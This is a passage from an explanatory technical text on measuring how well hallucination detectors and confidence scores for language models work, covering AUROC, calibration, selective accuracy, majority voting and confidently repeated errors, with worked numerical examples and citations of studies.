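With reliable labels, the measures are easy to calculate. Suppose a base model answers ten questions, six of them correctly, and a trust layer gives the answers these scores. In each row, coverage is the share of answers that would pass if the threshold were set just below that row's score, and selective accuracy is the share of passing answers that are correct.

| Score | Answer | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
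|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 10% | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | right | 20% | 1.00 |
| 0.88 | wrong | 30% | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | right | 40% | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | right | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | right | 60% | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | wrong | 70% | 0.71 |
| 0.40 | right | 80% | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | wrong | 90% | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | wrong | 100% | 0.60 |

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answers at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all four wrong ones. Those at 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60 score higher than three, and the one at 0.40 higher than two. That makes $4+4+3+3+3+2 = 19$ pairs in the correct order, so the AUROC is $19/24$, or 0.79. A tie would count as half a pair.

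### Precision, recall and why AUROC is not accuracy

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an operator has to choose one. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector flags the five answers that scored 0.60 or lower, and three of them are wrong. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is $3/5$ or 0.60. Its recall, the share of wrong answers that it flags, is $3/4$ or 0.75, because it misses the wrong answer that scored 0.88.

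The share of a detector's decisions that are correct depends on the threshold, but its AUROC does not, so an AUROC of 0.79 does not mean that 79% of decisions are correct. A decision is correct if the detector flags a wrong answer or passes a right one. Of the ten decisions here, eight are correct at a threshold of 0.55, seven at 0.7, and five at 0.92.

AUROC also doesn't reflect how common wrong answers are, which matters to whoever reviews the flags. Suppose a better base model produces ten times as many right answers with the same spread of scores, so that there are 60 right and four wrong. The AUROC is still 0.79 and the recall at a threshold of 0.7 is still 0.75. But the detector now flags 20 right answers along with three wrong ones, so its precision falls from 0.60 to 0.13, or about one error in every eight flagged answers. Published precision figures are therefore hard to interpret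 without the base model's error rate.

### Selective accuracy

The last two columns of the table form a selective accuracy curve, which shows an operator how accuracy changes with the share of answers shown. Showing every answer gives an accuracy of 60%, and showing only the top-ranked half gives 80%. With a score that ranked answers at random, accuracy would stay at about 60% whatever the share. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses a more general version, the quality–retention curve, which also works when answers have degrees of quality.

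A stricter threshold can lower selective accuracy. Reducing coverage from 60% to 30% lowers it from 0.83 to 0.67, because the stricter threshold removes three right answers and keeps the wrong one scored 0.88. With only ten answers, one confident error has a large effect. In a large test, a drop in accuracy at the highest thresholds would be more worrying, because it would mean that the model's most confident answers include a group of errors that no higher threshold can remove without also discarding many right answers.

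### Calibration error and the Brier score

To calculate calibration error, the tester sorts the answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score, $\text{conf}_b$, with its share of right answers, $\text{acc}_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error, $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose one bin holds scores up to 0.5 and another holds higher scores. The lower bin has four answers with an average score of 0.35, and 25% of them are right. The upper bin has six answers with an average score of 0.83, and 83% are right. The calibration error is $0.4 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.003$, or about 0.04.

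This low error depends on the choice of bins. Five equal bins give 0.14, and ten give 0.29. With ten bins, most contain a single answer, so their accuracy can only be 0% or 100%, and even perfectly calibrated scores would show a large error. Two bins hide the overconfidence at the top, where four answers have an average score of 0.90 but only three are right. A calibration error is only meaningful with hundreds of answers, and errors from two studies are comparable only if both used the same bins.

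The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The ten answers have a Brier score of 0.175, and the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.88 accounts for 44% of the total squared error. Training with calibration rewards uses the same squared penalty.

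Two changes to the scores show that ranking and calibration are separate properties. The first replaces each score $s$ with $0.9 + s/10$, which puts all the scores between 0.92 and 0.995, much like the percentages that many models output. The second gives every answer a score of 0.6, the base model's accuracy. The calibration errors in the table use two bins.

| Scores | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
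|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.175 |
| Squeezed between 0.92 and 0.995 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.360 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |

The squeezed scores keep the ranking but are poorly calibrated, while the constant score is calibrated but can't rank the answers. Poor calibration is easier to fix than a missing ranking, because an operator with labelled answers can recalibrate the scores without changing their order.

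A vendor's claim that a score is calibrated is therefore worth testing, but calibration alone is not enough. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) examines detectors whose providers describe their outputs as probabilities or calibrated scores. Besides calibration error, it reports the share of the detectors' mistakes made with at least 0.9 confidence. Operators who act automatically on high scores need to know that share.

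### How much could be chance

Ten answers are far too few for a real test. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.79 runs from about 0.5, which is no better than chance, to about 1, which is perfect.

The precision of an AUROC estimate depends more on whether there are enough answers in the smaller group, right or wrong, than on the total number of answers. With 500 answers, half of them wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. If only 25 of the 500 are wrong, the margin is about 0.09, and adding more right answers barely reduces it. A tester needs about 2,000 questions to collect 100 wrong answers from a model that is right 95% of the time.

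Having too few right answers causes the same problem. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested detectors on two small models that run on a user's own device. The models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 trivia questions correctly, and the 95% intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. For the Llama model, a simple comparison of the words in different samples had an AUROC of 0.836, ahead of SelfCheckGPT at 0.723 and semantic entropy at 0.691, but this lead was not statistically significant.

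Testers usually calculate an interval for the AUROC with the bootstrap. They draw questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size, and then recalculate the AUROC. They repeat this a thousand or more times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the test includes several answers to each question, those answers should be drawn together, because they are not independent.

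To compare two scores, the tester should use the same redrawn questions for both and calculate an interval for the difference, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* does. Hard questions tend to affect both scores, so this interval can show a consistent difference even when the separate intervals overlap. This method doesn't help if someone tried twenty methods and reported only the winner, because that result will be partly due to luck.

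### Baselines that any score should beat

A score should detect errors clearly better than answer length does, because wrong answers are often longer, even when answers are labeled accurately. Using labels from a model judge, *The Illusion of Progress* found that the average length of ten samples had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider for Llama, at 0.721 and 0.773. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, length alone had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and question type raised it only to 0.858. On short, targeted questions, however, length had an AUROC of 0.449, slightly worse than chance.

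If length also predicts errors in the live system, an operator can legitimately use it. But a score that requires ten samples may only be measuring something that a word count would reveal. One check is to match right and wrong answers by length, so that length can no longer separate them. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) did this for answers based on retrieved documents, which reduced the AUROC of length to between 0.50 and 0.53. If a score still separates right from wrong answers after matching, it must be measuring something other than length.

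Another check is to measure how strongly a score correlates with length among equally correct answers. *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a score based on the first token of the answer. After controlling for correctness, the correlation almost disappeared on questions about less popular topics, but a small correlation remained on trivia for two of the three models.

Question difficulty can also inflate an AUROC. Suppose a test mixes 50 easy questions, of which the model gets 90% right, with 50 hard ones, of which it gets 50% right. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.74, even though it doesn't depend on the model's answers. A tester can detect this by reporting results for each type of question separately.

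A stricter test compares the scores of right and wrong answers to the same question. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) calls this within-question AUROC. Any method that gives one score per question, as semantic entropy does, gets exactly 0.5, though an operator can still use it to choose which questions to send to a person. Amit and colleagues make a similar distinction for long answers, where a score may rank the parts of an easy answer above those of a hard one yet fail to find the errors within either. In their tests of more than 50 models, confidence often failed to separate right from wrong in the smallest units, such as single matrix entries, even when it worked better for whole lines.

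The baseline for calibration is a constant score, which gives every answer the base model's accuracy, $a$. It needs no extra calls and has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$. For a model that is right 95% of the time, this is 0.0475, so a vendor's Brier score of 0.05 would be slightly worse than giving every answer 0.95.

### Why trivia results may not carry over

Most tests of these methods used public trivia questions, because their short answers are easy to label. Short answers are also easy to compare, which helps agreement scores. Because the questions are public, they may have appeared in a model's training data. If so, the model gives stable answers to the questions it has memorized and varied answers to the rest, which would make agreement look more informative than it is on a company's private questions.

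A score's accuracy can differ sharply between sets of questions. Li and colleagues found that SelfCheckGPT, used with Qwen3-8B, had an AUROC of 0.84 on trivia but only 0.55 on questions in a conversation about a passage. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about scientists that models can answer wrongly even when they can state the relevant facts separately. Detectors based on uncertainty reached only 0.53 to 0.58. A checker given full profiles of the scientists reached 0.987, so the errors were easy to recognize with that information.

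Every detector that Chen and colleagues tested on TRIVIA+ also got worse on long documents. SelfCheckGPT using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had an F1 of 0.739 when the document was under 1,000 characters and 0.508 when it was over 5,000. A score that does well on trivia is worth trying on other material, but an operator can't assume that it will rank answers equally well there or that the same threshold will work.

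### What to ask of a benchmark

These questions apply to a published paper as much as to a vendor's web page:

- Who or what labelled the answers, and how often did people agree with a sample of the labels?
- Did refusals count as wrong, and did the errors occur naturally?
- How many wrong answers were there, and how wide are the confidence intervals?
- Did the developers choose the method, weights or threshold using the test questions?
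- How did answer length do, and how did a plain agreement score do with the same number of model calls?
- At a stated threshold, what were the precision, recall and coverage, and how often was the base model wrong?
- If the score is supposed to be a probability, what was its calibration error, with how many bins, and how many wrong answers scored above 0.9?
- Which version of which model wrote the answers, and how similar were the questions to the ones that your users ask?

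## Whether the detector can be more accurate than the model it checks

A claim that a detector is "more accurate than the model" could be about any of three things:

- whether the detector's verdicts of "right" or "wrong" are correct more often than the model's answers
- whether the answers that pass are correct more often than the model's answers as a whole
- whether the highest-scoring of several answers is correct more often than a single answer

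The same detector can succeed at helping a trust layer withhold wrong answers and fail at helping it replace them. The trust layer can withhold an answer with only evidence that the answer is probably wrong, but it also needs a better answer to make a replacement.

### Verdicts compared with answers

A verdict is correct if the detector passes a right answer or flags a wrong one. The model's accuracy counts all the right answers, both those that pass and those that the detector flags. Right answers that pass appear in both totals, so they cancel when one total is subtracted from the other:

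$$\text{detector accuracy} - \text{model accuracy} = \text{share flagged and wrong} - \text{share flagged and right}$$

The verdicts are therefore more accurate than the answers only if more than half of the flagged answers are wrong.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and the detector flags 150.

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
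| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The detector's verdicts are correct for 810 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so they are 87% accurate, three points below the model's 90%. The identity gives the same difference, because 6% of the answers are flagged and wrong and 9% are flagged and right.

An operator could still want this detector because it reduces the number of wrong answers that reach users from 100 to 40. Of the 850 answers that pass, 810 (95.3%) are right. Someone has to review the other 150 answers, 90 of which are also right.

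Whether a detector is more accurate than the model it checks depends on the model as much as on the detector. This detector flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If it did the same for a model that was right only 80% of the time, it would flag 120 wrong answers and 80 right ones in every 1,000. Its verdicts would be 84% accurate, four points better than the model. In general, a detector that flags a share $r$ of wrong answers and a share $f$ of right ones is more accurate than the model when the model's accuracy is below $r/(r+f)$, which is about 86% here. A vendor's claim that its detector is more accurate than the model can therefore become false when the base model is upgraded, even if the detector works exactly as well as before. If the model is right 99% of the time, a detector that catches 60% of the errors is more accurate than the model only if it flags fewer than 0.6%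 of the right answers.

Verdict accuracy is also easy to inflate when the model is poor. If a model is right 20% of the time, a detector that flags every answer gives correct verdicts 80% of the time but passes no answers. I think verdict accuracy is the least useful of the three comparisons for an operator because it treats a false alarm and a missed error as equally bad. A hospital, for example, would accept several false alarms to catch one wrong dose.

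### The answers that pass

The second comparison is much easier to win. The answers that pass are more accurate than the whole set whenever the detector flags a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. In the example, 90% of the right answers pass but only 40% of the wrong ones do, so right answers make up a larger share of the answers that pass than of the whole set. Any score with an AUROC above 0.5 meets this condition for at least one threshold.

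*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a good test of this on four models that were among the best in late 2025. It used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that are hard for language models. The detector was a very simple agreement score. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it declined to answer.

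Kalai and colleagues published each system's accuracy and a net score that subtracts a point for every wrong answer. The difference between the two is the error rate. Accuracy and the error rate can then be used to calculate how accurate each system was on the questions it answered.

| Model | Questions answered, no detector | Answers that were right | Questions answered, with detector | Answers that were right |
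|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 72% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 51% | 51% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 55% | 54% | 63% |

The answers that passed the detector were more accurate for all four models, by 8 to 22 percentage points. The detector's verdicts also seem to have been more accurate than the models' answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the detector removed wrong answers to about 19% of the questions and right answers to about 10%. For GPT-5, the figures were 30% and 7%. This assumes that each model's answers were much the same with and without the detector. However, the models got many of these questions wrong, and it would be harder for the verdicts to be more accurate than a system that is already right 95% of the time.

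All four systems would have scored lower with the detector on a leaderboard that counts right answers per question. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, because a declined question counts the same as a wrong answer. A published accuracy figure can therefore go down while the answers that users see become more reliable. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring discourages developers from adopting such checks.

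### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic might say that none of this should be possible. The argument goes:

1. The trust layer computes its score only from the base model's outputs.
2. The score therefore contains no knowledge that the model lacks.
3. A method with no knowledge beyond the model's cannot be more accurate than the model.
4. So the detector cannot be more accurate than the model.

The first premise is close to true. An entailment model adds some knowledge of language, but it does not check facts. The second premise more or less follows from the first. The third is weak, although it holds in one case.

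Suppose the question has two possible answers, such as whether the number opposite 4 on a dartboard is odd or even. The model gives "even" a probability of 0.6 and "odd" 0.4, so it answers "even". If those probabilities are calibrated, the answer's score is 0.6. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, the score of the preferred answer can never fall below one half. Any answer the detector flags is then at least as likely to be right as wrong, so the detector can't be more accurate than the model, though it can match the model's accuracy by passing every answer. Calling one of two answers wrong amounts to giving the other, so if the flags were correct more often than not, the model could have improved its accuracy by switching the flagged answers.

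The answers a detector passes can be more accurate than the model's answers as a whole, even when the detector's verdicts are less accurate than the model. Suppose half the questions have a calibrated score of 0.95 and the other half 0.60, so the model is right 77.5% of the time. A detector with a threshold of 0.9 passes only the first half, which is 95% right. Its verdicts are 67.5% accurate, because most of the answers it flags are right.

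With more than two possible answers, the sceptic can be wrong about the verdicts as well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. He has only one birthday, so at least two of those dates must be wrong. A reader can see this without knowing anything about him, and still has no idea what the right date is. (It is in the autumn, so all three were wrong.)

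Knowing that an answer is wrong takes less information than knowing the right one. If the answer is a day of the year and all 365 are equally likely, the best guess is right one time in 365, but a detector that labels the guess wrong is correct 364 times in 365. If an answer has a calibrated score of $c$, the best verdict on it is correct with probability $\max(c, 1-c)$. Averaged over many answers, this probability is never lower than the average of $c$, which is the model's accuracy. It is higher if some of the scores are below one half, which a two-option question rules out.

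A single answer also contains little of the model's output, and the third premise doesn't account for this. One model might give 18 a probability of 0.99 and another might give it 0.5, yet both can answer "18". A user who sees only the answer can't see that difference. A score can use it without adding outside knowledge, because the probability is part of the model's behaviour. The sceptic compares the score with everything the model could reveal, but people measure the accuracy of one answer.

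This can even help choose better answers. Suppose a model gives the answers 18, 16 and 20 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on questions like the dartboard one, and these match how often each kind of answer is right. A single random sample is then right with probability $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$, or 38%, while the most likely answer is right 50% of the time. For a one-word answer, a temperature of zero gives the same improvement. It may not after a long chain of reasoning, because choosing the most likely word at each step doesn't always lead to the most likely answer.

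The sceptic's argument still applies fully to repeated errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample. The extra samples then give no more sign of the error than the first answer did.

### A theorem about judging and generating

Kalai and colleagues proved a more general version of the point that judging takes less information than answering. They divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and a set of errors, $\mathcal{E}$, and compare two error rates. One, $\text{err}$, is the probability that the model generates an error. The other, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, is the error rate on an "is it valid?" test, in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model takes this test through its own probabilities, with a text counting as valid if the model gives it a probability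 above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

If the training data contain no errors, the theorem holds for any model, but it is informative only when the last two terms are small. The first is small when a question has many more wrong answers than valid ones. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about 0.005. The other term, $\delta$, measures a weak form of calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training distribution.

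Apart from small corrections, a model generates errors at least twice as often as it misclassifies texts on the test. If it misclassifies 20% of birthday statements, the rate at which it generates wrong birthdays must be at least 39.5% minus $\delta$.

The proof, which Kalai and colleagues also give in the 2026 paper, has a separate part for each of two kinds of misjudgement. Each error above the threshold adds $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ to the judging error, because random errors make up half the test. But the model generates that same error with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice that amount.

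The other misjudged texts are valid ones below the threshold, which add half their share of the training distribution to the judging error. If $\delta$ is small, the model generates texts from below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Each valid text there has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ under the model, so together they account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of what it generates. The rest of what it generates from below the threshold must be errors.

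In a related result for multiple-choice questions with $C$ options and one right answer, the factor of 2 becomes $2(1-1/C)$. This factor multiplies the lowest judging error that any model of the same type could reach with a threshold on its probabilities. It is 1.8 for ten options, 1.5 for four, and 1 for two, so judging has no guaranteed advantage when there are only two options.

The theorem undermines the sceptic's third premise, since the judge uses only the model's own probabilities. But it doesn't guarantee anything about detectors, because the test uses random errors and a detector judges the model's own answers. Two invented cases show how different the two tasks can be.

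- A model has no idea of someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and its error rate on the test is 50%. As a detector, it would be correct about 99.7% of the model's own answers, because nearly all of them are wrong.
- A model has learned a popular mistake and gives one wrong date a probability of 0.9 and the right date 0.1. The judge accepts both and rejects the other 363 dates, so its error rate on the test is only about 0.1%. As a detector, it would pass every answer the model gave, and 90% of them would be wrong.

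The bound is also weak when the model is poorly calibrated. Pretraining tends to make the calibration error $\delta$ small, but later training can make it large. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid all errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to the rest.

### Choosing an answer by its score

A trust layer can also use its scores to choose among several answers. Chen and Mueller tried this in 2023 with BSDetector, which scored each of the model's candidate answers against the same set of comparison answers. The system then showed the candidate with the highest score. Choosing among five candidates took ten times as much computation as a single answer. Athalye and colleagues reported similar tests of Cleanlab's product, TLM, in 2024. The table gives the share of questions each system got right.

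| Questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, one answer | Chosen by BSDetector | GPT-4, one answer | Chosen by TLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 47.5% | 69.4% | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| SVAMP (simpler maths) | 75.3% | 82.0% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| TriviaQA | 73.5% | 76.0% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.7% | 73.2% | | |
| ARC (school science) | | | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| Diagnosis from symptoms | | | 67.4% | 68.0% |

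These results come from models that are now several generations old, but they show that the gains depended heavily on the task. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 22 points with BSDetector and 9 with TLM, while accuracy on most other datasets rose by a point or less. An older model, Text-Davinci-003, improved from 12.5% to 16.8% on GSM8K and from 69.8% to 70.5% on trivia.

On trivia questions answered by GPT-4, TLM's score separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.812, but using it to choose among candidate answers raised accuracy by only 0.1 points. The AUROC mostly reflects how the score ranks answers to different questions, while choosing depends on how it ranks answers to the same question. Choosing also can't help when every candidate is wrong.

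### How much of the gain came from reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning is a simpler explanation for the large gain on GSM8K than a good trust score. BSDetector's comparison answers used such reasoning, so a candidate got a high score if it matched the answers that the model had reasoned its way to. Part of the score's benefit therefore came from the reasoning. Removing the step-by-step instruction lowered the AUROC much more on GSM8K than on trivia. Chen and Mueller didn't report how this affected the accuracy gains, but I expect the same pattern.

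Chen and Mueller's results table doesn't show whether the score added anything to what reasoning and repetition would have achieved alone, because it omits two comparisons that would have settled the question. The first is with the answer the model gives when asked to reason step by step, which takes one call. The second is with the most common of the five reasoned answers, which takes five calls.

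Results from the same period suggest that the trust score may not have added much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B, an early Google model, using step-by-step reasoning, got 56.5% of GSM8K questions right from one sample and 74.4% from the most common answer in 40 samples. That is a gain of about 18 percentage points without a trust score, though with a different model and many more samples.

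### Majority voting

Showing the most common of several sampled answers is called majority voting, or self-consistency. It is equivalent to choosing the answer with the highest score on the simplest agreement measure, which counts how many samples match each answer. To justify its extra computation, a more elaborate score therefore has to choose correct answers more often than majority voting does, not just more often than a single sample is correct.

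In majority voting, the right answer can win without appearing in most of the samples. Suppose it appears in 30% of samples, and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. With enough samples, the right answer will almost certainly get the most votes. But if one wrong answer appears in 40% of samples, a large vote will almost always be wrong, while a single sample would be right 30% of the time.

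That second case is common on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting could still have raised the average, because a question that the model gets right in 10% of samples can lose at most 10 percentage points, while one that it gets right in 60% can gain as many as 40. But an operator would like to know which questions to use voting on.

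Bahuguna tried using the model's confidence to choose between answers, but this failed. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the most common answer, the model still favored that sample's answer by a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, making it hundreds of millions of times more probable than the alternative. After reasoning, the model was about as confident in a minority answer as in a popular one.

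Giving more weight to confident samples doesn't seem to help either. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared plain voting with seven weighted methods, using eight samples per question from eight open models on five sets of maths, science and general questions. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set significantly beat plain voting after Althoubi corrected for the number of comparisons. Five looked significant before the correction, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted methods picked the same answer as plain voting 98.5% of the time and were right in 56.3% of the remaining cases. Even if plain voting had been wrong every time they disagreed, weighting would have added less than one percentage point to accuracy.

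Some of the signals were excellent at detecting errors. Output length had an AUROC of 0.965 on one set of questions, but using it didn't improve the choice of answers. Althoubi concludes that researchers should judge confidence signals by the decisions they lead to. That is sensible for choosing answers, though a signal that doesn't improve those choices may still be useful for flagging errors.

Showing the single most confident answer is riskier than using confidence to weight votes among sampled answers. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested both methods on the same 256 samples per question. Weighted voting got 79.63% right, while picking the most certain answer got 73.85%. One likely reason is that a confident mistake is more likely to rank first in a large set of samples, but a single such sample has little effect on a vote.

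Voting adds less accuracy as models improve. On a set of 500 maths problems, Althoubi found that going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for models that wrote out their reasoning first and 3.5 points for models that did not. The reasoning models were already about 95% accurate, and both groups achieved about a quarter of the improvement still possible. Switching on reasoning in a Qwen3 model also made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match, which makes a wrong majority more likely on the questions the model still gets wrong.

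In their 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues also had the same four models select the better of two answers, so flagging and choosing can be compared directly. Voting can't decide between two different answers, so the choice depended entirely on the model's judgement. Choosing raised each model's accuracy by only one or two points, for example from 71% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. The gains were statistically significant but small compared with the 8 to 22 points from declining when the answers differed. In a trust layer, it seems best to use voting to pick the answer, if extra samples are available, and the score to decide whether to show it.

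### Whether models judge answers better than they produce them

Self-evaluation could do better than this if models were good at recognizing right answers they can't reliably produce. Researchers call the difference between these two abilities the generation–verification gap, but define it in incompatible ways.

Papers define the gap between generation and verification differently. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time with one sample and 70% of the time when it picks one answer from 32 samples, and at least one of the 32 is right for 90% of the questions. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, would report a gap of about 10 points, which is the improvement from the model's own checking, so a larger gap is better. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) would report 20 points, which is the share of questions where the model produced a right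 answer but failed to pick it, so a larger gap is worse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a definition like the first but counts majority voting as a form of checking, so a positive gap there doesn't require the model to judge anything.

Song and colleagues found that filtering a model's answers by its own verdicts barely changed its accuracy on factual questions. They took 128 answers per question from pretrained Qwen2 models, filtered them by the probability the model gave to the verdict "Correct", and compared the accuracy before and after. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, got 41.5% of the factual questions right, and filtering changed this by less than half a percentage point. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. It didn't help the smaller Qwen2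 models on Sudoku, perhaps because they couldn't follow the steps needed to check a grid.

An earlier study, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues' *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024), likewise found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing an answer. A self-evaluation score could still detect errors well despite these results. Both studies tested whether a model could pick out the better answers to a given question, and a score can fail at that while still separating the questions a model usually answers correctly from those it usually gets wrong.

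Newer evidence is more favorable to judging, at least for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize each fact before they could produce it. When further training on unrelated facts made them forget, they first lost the ability to produce the answer, and they kept much of their ability to recognize it.

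Davidson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in leading commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it were shown a right score and a wrong score for the same game separately, it would accept only the right one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2%, both about 10%, and neither about 18%.

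The size of the gap depended on how much had been written about the subject. The models could often do neither task for winning lottery numbers, but they could do both for recent stock market prices. The gap was largest for facts between these extremes, which had apparently appeared in the training data often enough for a model to recognize them but not to recall them. Self-evaluation should be most useful for questions about such facts.

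However, the researchers supplied the wrong scores in this test. A trust layer has to judge wrong answers that the model produced itself, presumably because they seemed likely, and these should be harder to reject. Another experiment by Davidson and colleagues supports this. They asked the models whether a song had held a certain place in the American music charts in a given week. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held that place a week earlier or later. This difference in the wrong answers probably explains much of the conflict with Song and colleagues' result, although the models also differ by about two years of progress.

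Self-evaluation can also stay out of date after a model learns a new answer. When Davidson and colleagues trained the open models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. More reasoning does not reliably fix self-evaluation. At higher reasoning effort, OpenAI's models became more likely to accept both right and wrong statements, and their overall accuracy as judges hardly changed.

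Outside factual recall, studies usually find that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as the recurring result in a large literature, but also cites a software testing study in which models were better at writing a test's expected result than at telling which expected results were correct.

Judging an answer is especially hard when checking it requires redoing the work. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had models grade answers about statistics drawn from the research literature on perovskite solar cells. Without the reference answers, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the right answers because it could not recompute the statistics. The small open model Qwen3-14B accepted 45.7% of the wrong ones.

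Qwen3-14B's verdicts were correct 55.2% of the time. The published figures imply that about 21% of the answers it judged were right, so its verdicts were more than twice as accurate as the answers. But rejecting every answer would have produced correct verdicts about 79% of the time.

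## Errors the model repeats with confidence

Agreement scores can't detect repeated errors, because ten identical wrong answers score as high as ten identical right ones. Suppose a model's samples agree completely on 820 of 1,000 questions, and 800 of those answers are right. Even the strictest agreement threshold would accept all 820 answers, including the 20 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 97.6%.

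In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well common scores detect these errors. They counted an error as repeated if all 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 had the same meaning as the answer given at a temperature of zero. The table shows AUROC averaged over four open models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science.

| Score | Errors that vary between samples | Repeated errors |
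|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance at telling repeated errors from right answers. The model's samples vary a little for some right answers but hardly at all for repeated errors, so the errors get slightly lower uncertainty scores.

### How these errors arise

Tan and colleagues do not settle what causes these errors, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training. Outdated facts have the same effect as misconceptions. For example, a model trained before an election may name the previous office-holder in every sample.

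A model can also misread the question. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025), a Mistral model was asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* and answered "J.K. Rowling", the book's author, with a probability of 0.99. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) found a different error, in which models asked for a little-known person's occupation sometimes settle on a common answer such as "politician" and repeat it confidently.

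Training after pretraining can turn an unstable error into a repeated one without changing the facts the model has learned. Suppose a pretrained model gives the wrong answer 18 with a probability of 0.5. The chance that ten samples all give 18 is about 0.1%. If later training raises that probability to 0.95, the chance rises to about 60%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which model-written code varied less than the code in the training data, especially after training on human preferences. In that research, changing the temperature did not restore the variety.

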